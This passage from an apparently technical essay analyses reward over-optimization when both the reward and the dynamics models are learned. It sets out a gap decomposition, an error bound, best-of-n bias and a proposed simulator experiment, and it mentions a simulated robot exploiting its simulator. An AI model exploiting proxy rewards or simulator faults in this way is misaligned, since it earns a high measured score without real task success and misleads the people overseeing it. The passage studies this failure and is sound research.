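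In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Nathan Lambert, who also led the work on objective mismatch, calls simulator exploitation "a dual of over-optimization", as a description rather than a theorem. The formal result supports a weaker relation, since a mathematical duality normally works in both directions. His example is a simulated running robot that exploited its simulator. If an experiment treats the simulator as the truth, such behaviour raises true return and leaves no gap between proxy and true return.

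### When the rewards and the dynamics are both learned

Some systems learn a reward model and a dynamics model and train a policy on simulated episodes that the reward model scores. Write J(r, f) for a policy's return with reward function r and dynamics f, and mark the learned versions with a hat. Adding and subtracting J(r, f̂) splits the gap exactly:

J(r̂, f̂) − J(r, f) = [ J(r̂, f̂) − J(r, f̂) ] + [ J(r, f̂) − J(r, f) ].

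The first bracket is the reward model's error on the simulated episodes, and the second is the effect of wrong dynamics under the correct reward. The two can partly cancel, so a small total gap doesn't prove that both models are accurate.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a limit with a separate term for each error. For deterministic dynamics and an effective horizon h,

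gap ≤ h · ε_rew + h · γL_r(1 + L_π) / (1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) · ε_dyn.

Here ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π cap how much a small change in the input can change the next state, the reward and the chosen action, respectively. The limit holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, which makes the discounted effect of a state error shrink over time.

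The table shows how much each unit of error can add to the gap when L_r = 1 and the policy doesn't react to the state (L_π = 0).

| Source of error | h = 10 | h = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 10 | 100 |
| Dynamics model, if half of a state error survives each step | 16 | 196 |
| Dynamics model, if all of it survives | 90 | 9,900 |

If state errors fade quickly, the effect of wrong dynamics grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, as the effect of wrong rewards does. If state errors persist, the effect grows with the square of the horizon. At a constant KL per step, these rates correspond to d² and d⁴. The exponent therefore depends on the environment, even for one axis and one kind of error.

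Timor and colleagues checked the limit in 525 simulated configurations, and it held in all of them. The limit was typically about 65 times the real gap, but in the most extreme configurations the gap came within 0.1% of it.

They also measured how fast the two errors shrink with more data, in one artificial environment whose rules came from randomly initialized neural networks. With ten times as much data, the reward model's average squared error fell by about 89%, but the dynamics model's fell by only about 22%. One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, while a state consists of many. If this pattern held elsewhere, dynamics errors would account for a growing share of the gap as datasets grew, and a formula fitted to one dataset might not apply to a larger one. However, one artificial environment is weak evidence for this, and the experiment measured average errors, not the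 worst-case errors in the limit.

Another of their results shows why the method of optimization matters. For REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, noise that averages zero and varies independently from one reward to the next does not bias the policy's updates, and more episodes average it out. But best-of-n scores each candidate only once, so it favours candidates whose scores were raised by noise. A learned reward model's errors are usually more harmful, because the model gives the same wrong score each time it sees the same input. Timor and colleagues show that no number of episodes removes the effect of such a bias.

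### A test with one simulator

An experiment could test for a common curve by putting both kinds of error in the same task, with the same source of truth and the same candidates.

1. Choose a simulator with a known reward function and save 1,000 starting states. Random plans should earn a range of returns, so that rare successes don't determine the shape of the curve.
2. Train dynamics models of several sizes on one dataset. On the same data, train reward models of several sizes.
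3. At each starting state, draw 10,000 plans from a fixed distribution and run them all in the simulator without replanning. This gives the true return of every plan.
4. Score each plan in two ways: with the true reward on the events that a dynamics model predicts, and with a reward model on the real events.
5. For each way of scoring, calculate the predicted and true return of best-of-n for many values of n.

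The 10 million runs in the simulator can serve every learned model. As in the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues, one set of N plans also gives results for all smaller values of n. If the proxy ranks a plan i-th from the bottom, it is the best of a random subset of n with probability

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the true returns by these probabilities gives the average true return of best-of-n.

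To test whether the kind of error matters apart from its size, the researchers should compare dynamics models and reward models with similar average errors in predicted return. They could then fit each formula to the results for n up to 100 and check its predictions for larger n. If one formula predicted both sets of curves and its coefficients changed smoothly with model size, that would be strong evidence for a common form. If true return fell with learned rewards but levelled off with equally inaccurate dynamics, a common form would be unlikely, at least for that task.

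The test would be better at detecting a downturn than at identifying the curve's formula. d rises only from 1.2 to 2.9 between n = 10 and n = 10,000, and log d is close to a straight line over that range, so the parabola and the logarithmic curve would be hard to tell apart.

Zhang and Li have already collected data for a small version. They ran 64 plans per episode from the first round of the cross-entropy method, before any selection. These plans were sampled as in ordinary random shooting, so their scores and outcomes could show how true return changes with optimization pressure up to 3.17 nats. The top-ranked of the 64 was better on average than a random plan, and the same data could show whether picking the top-ranked plan from a smaller sample would have done better still.

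A full test would also require watching the plans with the highest true returns, in case they exploit faults in the simulator. It would require repeating the experiment with the cross-entropy method and with trained policies too, because best-of-10,000 reaches only 8.2 nats and selects plans that the original distribution could plausibly produce. Gao and colleagues needed different formulas for reinforcement learning and best-of-n even with the same reward models, so a curve that fits both settings under random shooting might not fit them under stronger planners.
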